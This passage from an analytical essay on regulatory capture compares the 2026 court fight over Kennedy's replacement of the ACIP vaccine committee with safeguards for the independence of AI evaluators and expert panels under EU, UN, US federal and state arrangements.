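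These figures come from members' own declarations, so they would miss ties that members hid. They also can't measure a shared outlook, which is the basis of a stronger argument for Kennedy's decision. Siri, a lawyer who brings vaccine cases and has represented Kennedy, says in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the former members cared almost exclusively about promoting vaccines and paid little attention to safety. This amounts to a charge of expert-group capture, which financial records can neither prove nor refute. A critic would need to show that ACIP repeatedly ignored safety evidence that its mandate required it to consider.

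The health department also made a democratic argument. It said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that the Trump administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority. *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* (Malone 2026), published on the website of one of the new members, similarly appeals to the administration's mandate to reform public health. Voters may reasonably expect a new government to change vaccine policy, but a secretary can reject a committee's advice and explain why without replacing its members.

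Kennedy's own interests also received less attention in this process than those of the members. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reported that he had made millions of dollars working with lawyers who were suing a vaccine manufacturer. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, has criticised his policies. Cabinet members have their own ethics rules, but a committee's conflict register doesn't record the interests of the person who chose its members.

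### Why a judge blocked the new members

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy concluded in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the new committee probably broke the 1972 Act. The ruling was preliminary and came before a full hearing of the case.

Murphy began with what ACIP is for, which is to advise on the use of vaccines. Its charter, which Kennedy himself had signed, required members to know about immunisation and public health, or to have expertise in using vaccines, in vaccine research, or in judging whether vaccines are safe and effective. Murphy then compared the 15 current members with these criteria:

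- six appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, including two recent appointees whom he simply assumed to be qualified;
- three had some relevant experience but not enough to count as expertise, such as a professor of operations management whose only two papers on vaccines had appeared a few months before his appointment;
- six appeared to have no relevant expertise, among them a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist and an emergency doctor.

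He accepted that many of these people were experts in their own fields. But he reasoned that a committee of non-experts doesn't represent a fair range of views within the relevant expert community, because its members aren't part of that community.

Murphy also faulted the way Kennedy chose the members. ACIP appointments had usually taken about two years and involved a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. On the most generous reading, Kennedy's first appointments took less than four months. The department did not explain why it abandoned the old procedure, and Murphy treated that omission as a separate legal fault.

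Because Murphy judged balance by expertise, he didn't have to decide how many critics of vaccines a committee should have. A critic with a strong record in vaccine research could meet his test, but so could a committee of 15 vaccine specialists who all thought alike. The test is therefore more useful against unqualified appointments than against capture by a qualified expert group.

Murphy also didn't rule on whether Kennedy had unduly influenced the committee, because the finding about its balance was enough. The case seemed well suited to test the part of the Act that deals most directly with capture by the appointing authority, but the ruling left that part untested.

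*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) reports that one of the blocked members, the management professor Retsef Levi, asked how a judge could be qualified to assess members' expertise. Kennedy once led Children's Health Defense, which publishes the tdefender newsletter and tried to join the lawsuit. Levi's objection is partly fair, since deciding whether two papers amount to expertise takes some knowledge of the field. But Murphy was mostly applying criteria that the health department had written. The department gave him only the short biographies on ACIP's website, and he acknowledged that fuller evidence might change his conclusion. Siri, who supports the new committee, also criticises the government for not filing the members' full records.

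### A committee that can't meet

Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, all except the two most recent, including four people whose experience he hadn't faulted. He also suspended three votes by the new committee and the CDC's January 2026 decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. The order did not reinstate the dismissed experts, so ACIP had too few members to issue recommendations.

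The government appealed only the block on the 13 members, so the old vaccine schedule will stay in force for now even if the government wins. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron of the First Circuit said Murphy's order didn't explain why blocking the members was legally justified, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the block protected public health. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

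The health department has rewritten ACIP's charter, widening the criteria for membership (Pkhakadze, 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope*). The department told CIDRAP that the new text clarifies the committee's role and improves transparency. The medical groups' lawyer called it an attempt to make things look better on paper. The change exposes a weakness in Murphy's approach of measuring members against the charter, because the official who appoints them can change the charter's requirements. In December 2025 the government had also dropped a general rule requiring agencies to write a plan for balancing each committee.

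The department has done something similar with the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which advises it on wider vaccine policy. CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee* reported that the revised charter urges members to consider "alternatives" to vaccination, such as a healthy lifestyle. An agency can therefore steer a committee by changing its task as well as its members.

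People on both sides of the dispute, including Siri and experts cited in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, say that Kennedy could have appointed a new ACIP at any time. The government's lawyer told the appeal court that any new committee would face another lawsuit. On 30 October the department finally invited nominations, with a deadline of 31 December. *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* (Demasi, 2026) reports that the notice doesn't specify whether the department will replace the whole committee. ACIP has cancelled three meetings. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* (Jaxen, 2026) gives the dates of the next one as 24 to 26 February 2027.

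The delay may make patients wait longer for insurers to cover new vaccines. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but ACIP hasn't recommended it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) explains that a recommendation in December 2026 could have obliged many insurers to cover it from January 2028, while one in January 2027 might not take effect until January 2029. With no meeting before February, the later date looks likely, although insurers may choose to pay sooner. Blocking an unqualified committee may well have prevented bad advice, but it left the country without new vaccine advice for most of a year.

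### Terms, nominations, dismissal and the courts

Pruitt and Kennedy used conflict-of-interest rules to justify replacing one group of committee members with another. An official could do something similar to an AI panel. Barring recent developer staff would remove people sympathetic to the industry, while barring people with grants from foundations worried about extinction would remove much of the existing safety community. Four safeguards could make this harder.

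Staggered terms are meant to stop one government from choosing a whole panel at once. If seats fall vacant at an even rate, a president who serves four years fills every seat when terms last four years, two thirds when they last six, and half when they last eight. Terms have to be longer than eight years to keep such a president from choosing half the panel. But long terms also let an established outlook persist, which is a particular problem in AI because the technology changes fast. And staggering achieves little if the official can dismiss everyone, as Kennedy did with members serving overlapping terms.

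Outside nomination widens the choice of candidates, but it matters who nominates them. ACIP used to seek names from its current and past members, medical organisations and contacts in vaccine science. This was a good way to find qualified people, but they were likely to agree with the existing members. An AI panel would have the same problem if it took nominations only from existing evaluators, so it could also ask hospitals, consumer groups and university departments in other fields.

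Congress can also write the qualifications into law, so that an official can't quietly change them. The Clean Air Act reserves seats on the clean air committee for a doctor, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state pollution agency. Pruitt's ban couldn't abolish those seats, but the EPA still had a wide choice because many people meet each description.

A rule that members could be removed only for cause would have done the most to prevent the mass dismissals. Officials would have had to show misconduct, neglect or a serious undeclared conflict of interest by each member they wanted to dismiss. Sixteen of the 17 ACIP members had declared no conflicts, so Kennedy would have needed other evidence against them. Romanik argues in *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics* that the old arrangement relied on health secretaries' restraint, and wants Congress to adopt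 this rule for ACIP, along with fixed qualifications and an open appointment process.

Protecting panel members from dismissal would also keep in place a panel that one expert group had already captured, because a shared outlook isn't misconduct. It may also be unconstitutional for panels whose advice has legal force. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a health panel whose recommendations bind insurers, partly because the health secretary could dismiss its members at will. A panel that only advises on AI risks would be easier to protect than one that decides whether a developer may release a model.

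Judicial review works even when the official who appoints a panel doesn't want to cooperate, but it is slow. Murphy suspended the new ACIP members nine months after Kennedy dismissed the old ones, and by then the new committee had voted on three sets of vaccine recommendations. The courts mostly objected that officials had failed to explain their decisions or follow procedures, so a more careful official might have made similar changes lawfully.

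The courts' power to undo such decisions may shrink too. In October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop judges from cancelling unlawful agency rules for everyone, or at least to limit the practice, according to WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026). That case concerns medical bills, and it isn't clear how much a ruling would affect committees. But relief limited to the people who sued would be hard to apply to an advisory panel, because its membership is the same for everyone.

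A court that blocks a badly chosen panel can't easily create a good one in its place. A law could reduce the damage by letting members stay until the government has properly appointed their successors. ACIP could then have kept meeting during the lawsuit, and Kennedy would have had a reason to appoint qualified replacements quickly.

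## How far do today's AI bodies and laws apply these lessons?

By December 2026 governments had set up expert panels on AI, institutes that test models, and laws on who may audit developers. Most of these arrangements restrict evaluators' financial ties. Few stop a developer from choosing its own evaluator, and hardly any guard against evaluators all sharing one outlook. A dash in the table means published summaries of the scheme do not settle the point.

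| | Who appoints or licenses | Who pays | Barred ties | Required expertise | What the public sees | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | EU | Dependence on any AI provider | Scientific or technical knowledge of AI | Members' declared interests | European Commission |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | Three governments and a private fund | Panel decides | Mix of disciplines and regions | Report and donors' names | Panel itself |
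| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Britain | – | Diverse expertise | Report, which can note dissent | International advisers |
| British and American institutes | Government departments | Taxpayers | General rules for public employees | – | What the institutes publish | Ministers |
| California | State agency | Developer may pay | Ties that impair independence | Whatever the audit needs | Auditors' details and procedures | State agency |
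| Illinois | Nobody; the developer hires | Developer | Any financial interest except the fee | Safety of advanced AI | Audit report | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | US Commerce Department | – | Department decides | Department decides | Developers' safety plans | Department |

### The EU panel: exclude conflicts or manage them?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a panel of independent scientific experts to help enforce it. The panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a warning that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems, and their declarations of interests must be public.

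The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected to the Act's wording about "actively managing" conflicts. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it argued that AI companies have put so much money into universities and think tanks that nobody can manage the resulting conflicts, so the Commission should appoint only people who have none. It added that an AI developer could bring a legal challenge against an EU decision because the experts behind it weren't objectively impartial, as a drug company had successfully done in March 2024. ICCL suggested that if the Commission couldn't find enough experts without conflicts, it should put those with conflicts on the Act's separate advisory forum. They could then contribute knowledge without sitting on the panel, much like the invited specialists at the cancer agency IARC.

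ICCL thought the Commission could easily fill the seats, because European governments already fund excellent academics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, thought expertise on those risks was scarce worldwide. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) calculated that one member from each EU and EFTA country would still leave 29 seats, some of which could go to people from elsewhere. The two groups may have had different experts in mind. Europe has plenty of specialists in law, rights and social science, but far fewer people who have tested advanced models, and many of those have worked with developers. ICCL's ban would therefore limit the panel's choice of candidates most for its technical seats.

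The Future of Life Institute also wanted the rules to name the disciplines. It listed machine learning, model testing, safety engineering, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, ethics and social science, and wanted each represented proportionately, with particular attention to technical depth. Naming the fields makes it harder to appoint 60 people who think alike. But the institute also wanted the panel's expertise to target the areas with the greatest systemic risks, and somebody has to decide what those are before the panel exists. A group with firm views on that question, such as the institute, could shape the panel without nominating anyone.

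The institute's proposal on voting is easier to support. The draft required a qualified majority for an alert. If that meant two thirds of a 60-member panel, an alert would need 40 votes, and 21 members could block it. Under the simple majority that the institute proposed, an alert would need 31 votes, and blocking it would take 30 members. An alert only obliges the AI Office to consider acting, so a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. The institute also asked the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision after each alert. Otherwise, the office could ignore its advisers without the public knowing.

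### The UN panel and its first report

The UN's AI panel started with almost no rules. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states sets the procedures, including the policy on conflicts of interest. On the AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules. This protects the panel from governments, as richer countries particularly wanted, but it lets the panel's leaders decide how strictly to police themselves and their colleagues.

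Oweke reports that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Four members don't have enough votes to control the panel, but they may have more influence over drafting, because few of the others will know as much about how the companies' systems work. These four people could not have joined under the EU's rule.

The panel published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the report on several grounds. The report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omitted how much they gave, on what conditions, and any declarations of members' interests. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the report presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member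 endorses every point". The report also warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, but it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do.

Tucker and colleagues' most serious criticism is about the choice of subjects. The report concentrated on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and gave much less space to the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel didn't explain how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the membership. Tucker and colleagues don't doubt those members' integrity, and they say that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture.

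One preliminary report is also far from enough to show capture, which would take repeated departures from a mandate. The priorities could be right, and governments may have appointed these researchers because their subject is important. The critics have leanings too. They study AI policy and the effects of AI on people and institutions, roughly the subjects they want the panel to cover more fully, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. A published list of the topics the panel considered, with each member's ratings, would be better evidence than either side's reputation.

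For declarations of interest, the panel could copy other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts members' forms in a searchable database, while the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public database, together with rules on when members must step aside. They also want the panel's scientific work separated from its secretariat, which sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job because UN agencies compete for money and influence over AI. The separation deserves more attention than it has received, because a secretariat can shape a report through its drafting.

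The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement better, at least on paper. Under its published principles (*International AI Safety Report*, 2024), authors should explain where and why experts disagree, and the report can note dissenting views if attempts at consensus fail. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report after an international summit in 2023, and a panel representing thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises him. The panel comments on the text but doesn't approve it, whereas governments on the climate panel approve the summary line by line. The report therefore depends less on political bargaining and more on its chair's judgement.

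Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. He is one of the most respected researchers in the field, so two organisations could easily have picked him independently. But if the two reports agree, a government has less confirmation than it may think. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the two reports would be equivalent to 1.3 independent reports under the formula for independent judges. The UN panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, has a different background, which may reduce the overlap.

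### Institutes inside departments that promote business

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the technology department, which also wants the country's AI industry to grow. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in its present form, so no law establishes it. A draft bill of June 2026 would formally establish CAISI but keep it inside the Commerce Department, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

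Both institutes employ public officials, who are subject to their governments' general conflict-of-interest rules. American criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, and British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their duties. These rules cover shares and outside jobs, but they don't require a mix of disciplines or stop a minister from changing what an institute studies, as happened in Britain in 2025.

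The American government has also acted on AI risks without much public explanation. Tucker and colleagues describe a Commerce Department directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department reversed it after 18 days, and officials made both decisions at their own discretion instead of following a process set by law. The following month, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the secrecy of the government's assessments, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are too harsh or too lenient. Giving CAISI a legal right to publish its findings, like the one Britain's food agency has, would help even if the centre stayed where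 it is.

### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations. From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to be registered before they check whether companies' controls on AI meet state law. Later that month, Newsom ordered officials to move faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines as May 2027 for the designation criteria and December 2027 for the main work on the register.

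The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) goes well beyond a general demand for independence:

- an auditor must refuse an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- it may not audit its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the company;
- nobody may work on the audit who held a job at the company in the previous 12 months with real responsibility for its subject;
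- nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while auditing it.

The last rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic during an assessment in November 2026, if the law had been in force and had covered that kind of assessment. But the rule applies only until the audit ends. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for the next 12 months, but legislators dropped this provision. An evaluator who hopes for a job can therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit is over.

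Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, so accounting firms don't have to follow two codes. California's accountancy board investigates complaints about these accountants, but its experience is with financial audits, and it may be unfamiliar with the ties that matter in AI, such as access to the next model.

SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the evaluator. The fee must be a reasonable market rate and can't depend on the result, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but an evaluator who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Certification didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. The agency can suspend an evaluator for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity. But neither law requires anyone to repeat a sample of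 evaluations, so the agency may have to wait for a complaint.

SB 813 also requires the agency to set up working groups on standards and on the criteria for designation, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer groups, trade unions and universities, among others, "as appropriate". The law thus guarantees a place only to developers and to the expert community that critics call a monoculture. The agency may invite others to join, and it would be wise to do so. Requiring the engineers to come from competing companies offers little protection, because all the companies gain from criteria that are easy to meet.

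The first draft of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify models. If a certified model then hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit counts as evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This is an important improvement because a developer has much less to gain from finding a lenient evaluator.

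A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its members would have included a representative of a larger AI business, one of a smaller business, an academic who researches AI safety, and a representative of civil society. Legislators removed the commission in August 2026, along with the state's duty to write minimum safety standards. In a letter, BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed both changes and a clarification that no company has to hire an evaluator. The letter shows that the industry liked the amendments, but not that it caused them, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard it would not prove capture. Still, the amendments left California with a system for approving evaluators but no requirement that companies hire one.

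### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a bill in Congress

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and that the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of audit reports. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced AI, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Auditors can also see unredacted versions of documents that the developer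 has published only in part, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This is more access than most evaluators have been able to negotiate.

The developer chooses the auditor, and the table of American laws by Kalkar and colleagues lists no authority that licenses auditors. The audit's scope is also a weakness. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with the part of the law about its safety framework, a document that the developer writes. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 20 days and manages 15, while another promises three days and manages three. The auditor has to report a failure at the first company but not at the second, although the first tested five times as long. Auditors must also make recommendations, so a good auditor can say that a framework is too weak, but the developer will still have complied with it.

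The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would separate these questions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, while an auditor would check whether the developer follows it. Kalkar and colleagues report that the IVO would repeat its assessment every six months. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue and says that the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there are enough IVOs. This monitoring is sensible in such a small field, because a shortage would put pressure on the government to license IVOs that are weak or have conflicts of interest.

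The bill leaves most of the rest to one official. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary appoints. The Under Secretary would write the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest, funding and licences. A secretary who wanted friendlier evaluators could therefore change the rules rather than replace people, much as the health department rewrote the charter of its vaccine committee. Congress could prevent this by putting the main conflict-of-interest rules in the law, as California did. The bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

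The draft bill of June 2026 had a similar licensing system, with CAISI in charge. It would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. This would have kept developers from silencing a critical IVO by suing it. But IVOs would have had less reason to be thorough, because victims couldn't have sued them for carelessly approving a dangerous model.

Connecticut is trying IVOs on a small scale. Under a law of May 2026, its consumer protection department can select up to five to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. The scheme is voluntary, and a company whose system passes can use the result in its defence in civil cases. A favourable finding is therefore worth money to the company, so it matters who picks the IVO. Suppose all five IVOs are honest, but each independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a danger. A company that can try all five has a 67%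 chance of finding one that will approve a dangerous system, compared with 20% if the state assigns one at random. The pilot is also a good opportunity to give two IVOs the same system and compare their reports, an experiment that the AI field badly needs.

Other states have been more cautious or less demanding. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but would let them choose which risks to assess. Even an honest evaluator could keep its licence for years without assessing harms outside its speciality.

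### What California's experts recommended in November

Newsom's order of September 2026 also convened four experts to propose changes to California's laws. They were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who proposed regulatory markets; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. Their report appeared on 18 November.

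It would reverse much of what legislators cut in August. The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to accept independent testing during training, development and use, according to the governor's announcement in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license IVOs and could withdraw a licence from any that lost their independence or competence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts also want California to consider having the state assign evaluators to developers.

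AI law has so far avoided this part of the Gujarat reform. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, had told state senators the month before that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. If the state made the assignments, an evaluator who published an unwelcome report would not lose her next contract for it. She would still need the developer's cooperation during the work, so a law would also have to guarantee access. Legislators can also satisfy the word "consider" without changing anything.

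The experts proposed funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay evaluators. This could help universities and small evaluators that can't afford to run large models, if they get a share of the computers. But because the surcharge rises with the amount of evaluation, it makes each extra test slightly more expensive for the developer. A fee based on revenue would raise money without that effect.

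The report deals only with catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The mandate probably narrowed the report more than the membership did, because Newsom's order had asked about emergency shutdowns, on-site auditors and reports of serious incidents, and the four authors aren't a group of biosecurity or hacking specialists who would naturally overlook other harms. Some of them argue that these harms will be easier to evaluate once the state has qualified auditors for catastrophic risks. This is true of contracts, secure computers and licensing procedures, but less true of people, because a licensed expert on viruses isn't necessarily an expert on children's mental health.

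California had not enacted any of this by early December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he didn't say in his statement who should assign evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, giving them a place inside the company and much the same access as employees. Anthropic then reached its agreements with Accenture and METR. In his order, Newsom asked whether the law should require something similar. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes a proposal to station a designated IVO in each leading developer's offices.

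Embedding evaluators mainly gives them more time. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra, whereas an embedded evaluator can follow a model through months of training. She can ask an engineer what a confusing log means and notice when a planned test is quietly dropped from the schedule. She can also see models that the company uses only internally, which may be dangerous before anyone considers releasing them.

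But she will also eat lunch with the people she is evaluating, and may come to think of herself as one of them, as the bank regulator in Kwak's anecdote did. The earlier measure of accuracy gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an outsider with a few days estimates a model's danger with an error variance of 4 and no bias, while months of access reduce an embedded evaluator's variance to 1. Embedding then makes a single evaluator more accurate unless it gives her a bias of more than about 1.7. If four evaluators average their estimates, the limit falls to about 0.9, because averaging reduces variance but not a shared bias. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast embedded evaluators become friendlier to the developer. But by this reasoning, embedding suits a small team with poor access better than a large one that can already see what it needs.

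Kalkar and colleagues worry instead that evaluators who work inside developers will mostly answer developers' questions. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives its patients safe doses needs someone to watch the system in use on a ward, which an evaluator in Anthropic's offices can't do. They also report that disputes have already begun over what embedded evaluators may publish.

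More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September on the conditions for such work. Jefferson Public Radio reported that they want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. The last condition is especially useful because an evaluator who was too lenient with the developer could be contradicted by someone who had seen the same evidence. A developer could also rotate embedded staff every few months and have colleagues who never work on site write the conclusions.

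Anthropic's two arrangements differ in how well they could meet these conditions. METR takes no money from developers and has published criticism of Anthropic. Accenture is a commercial contractor with other business to protect. If its work counted as an audit under AB 1405, California's agency could reasonably ask from 2029 whether Accenture's separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools impairs its independence. Anthropic has endorsed paying evaluators from a common pool, which would remove some of the problem, but a pool would require a law or the participation of other companies.

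### Promises without enforcement

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, relies mostly on disclosure. That disclosure revealed that SecureBio's test of Astra was too short, but the standard couldn't make OpenAI extend the test. Its question about team members' jobs at developers covers only current jobs, while AB 1405 covers the previous 12 months and any job talks during the audit. The forum could adopt both rules without waiting for 2029. Because established evaluators run the forum, outsiders should have a say before any government turns AEF-1 into a licensing requirement.

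The White House accord of 29 September 2026 requires even less of evaluators. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of the present system, in which developers choose and pay their evaluators, and fear that it will devalue independent verification.

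Voluntary schemes can lead developers to do more than a law would require. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for an assessor to persuade them to make deeper changes. Anthropic's agreement with METR probably goes further than any legislature would have demanded in 2026. But a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and is most likely to do so when an evaluator has found something serious. The same firm could do much the same audit under the accord or the Illinois law, but the Illinois law would require a developer that dismissed the firm to hire another independent auditor that year.
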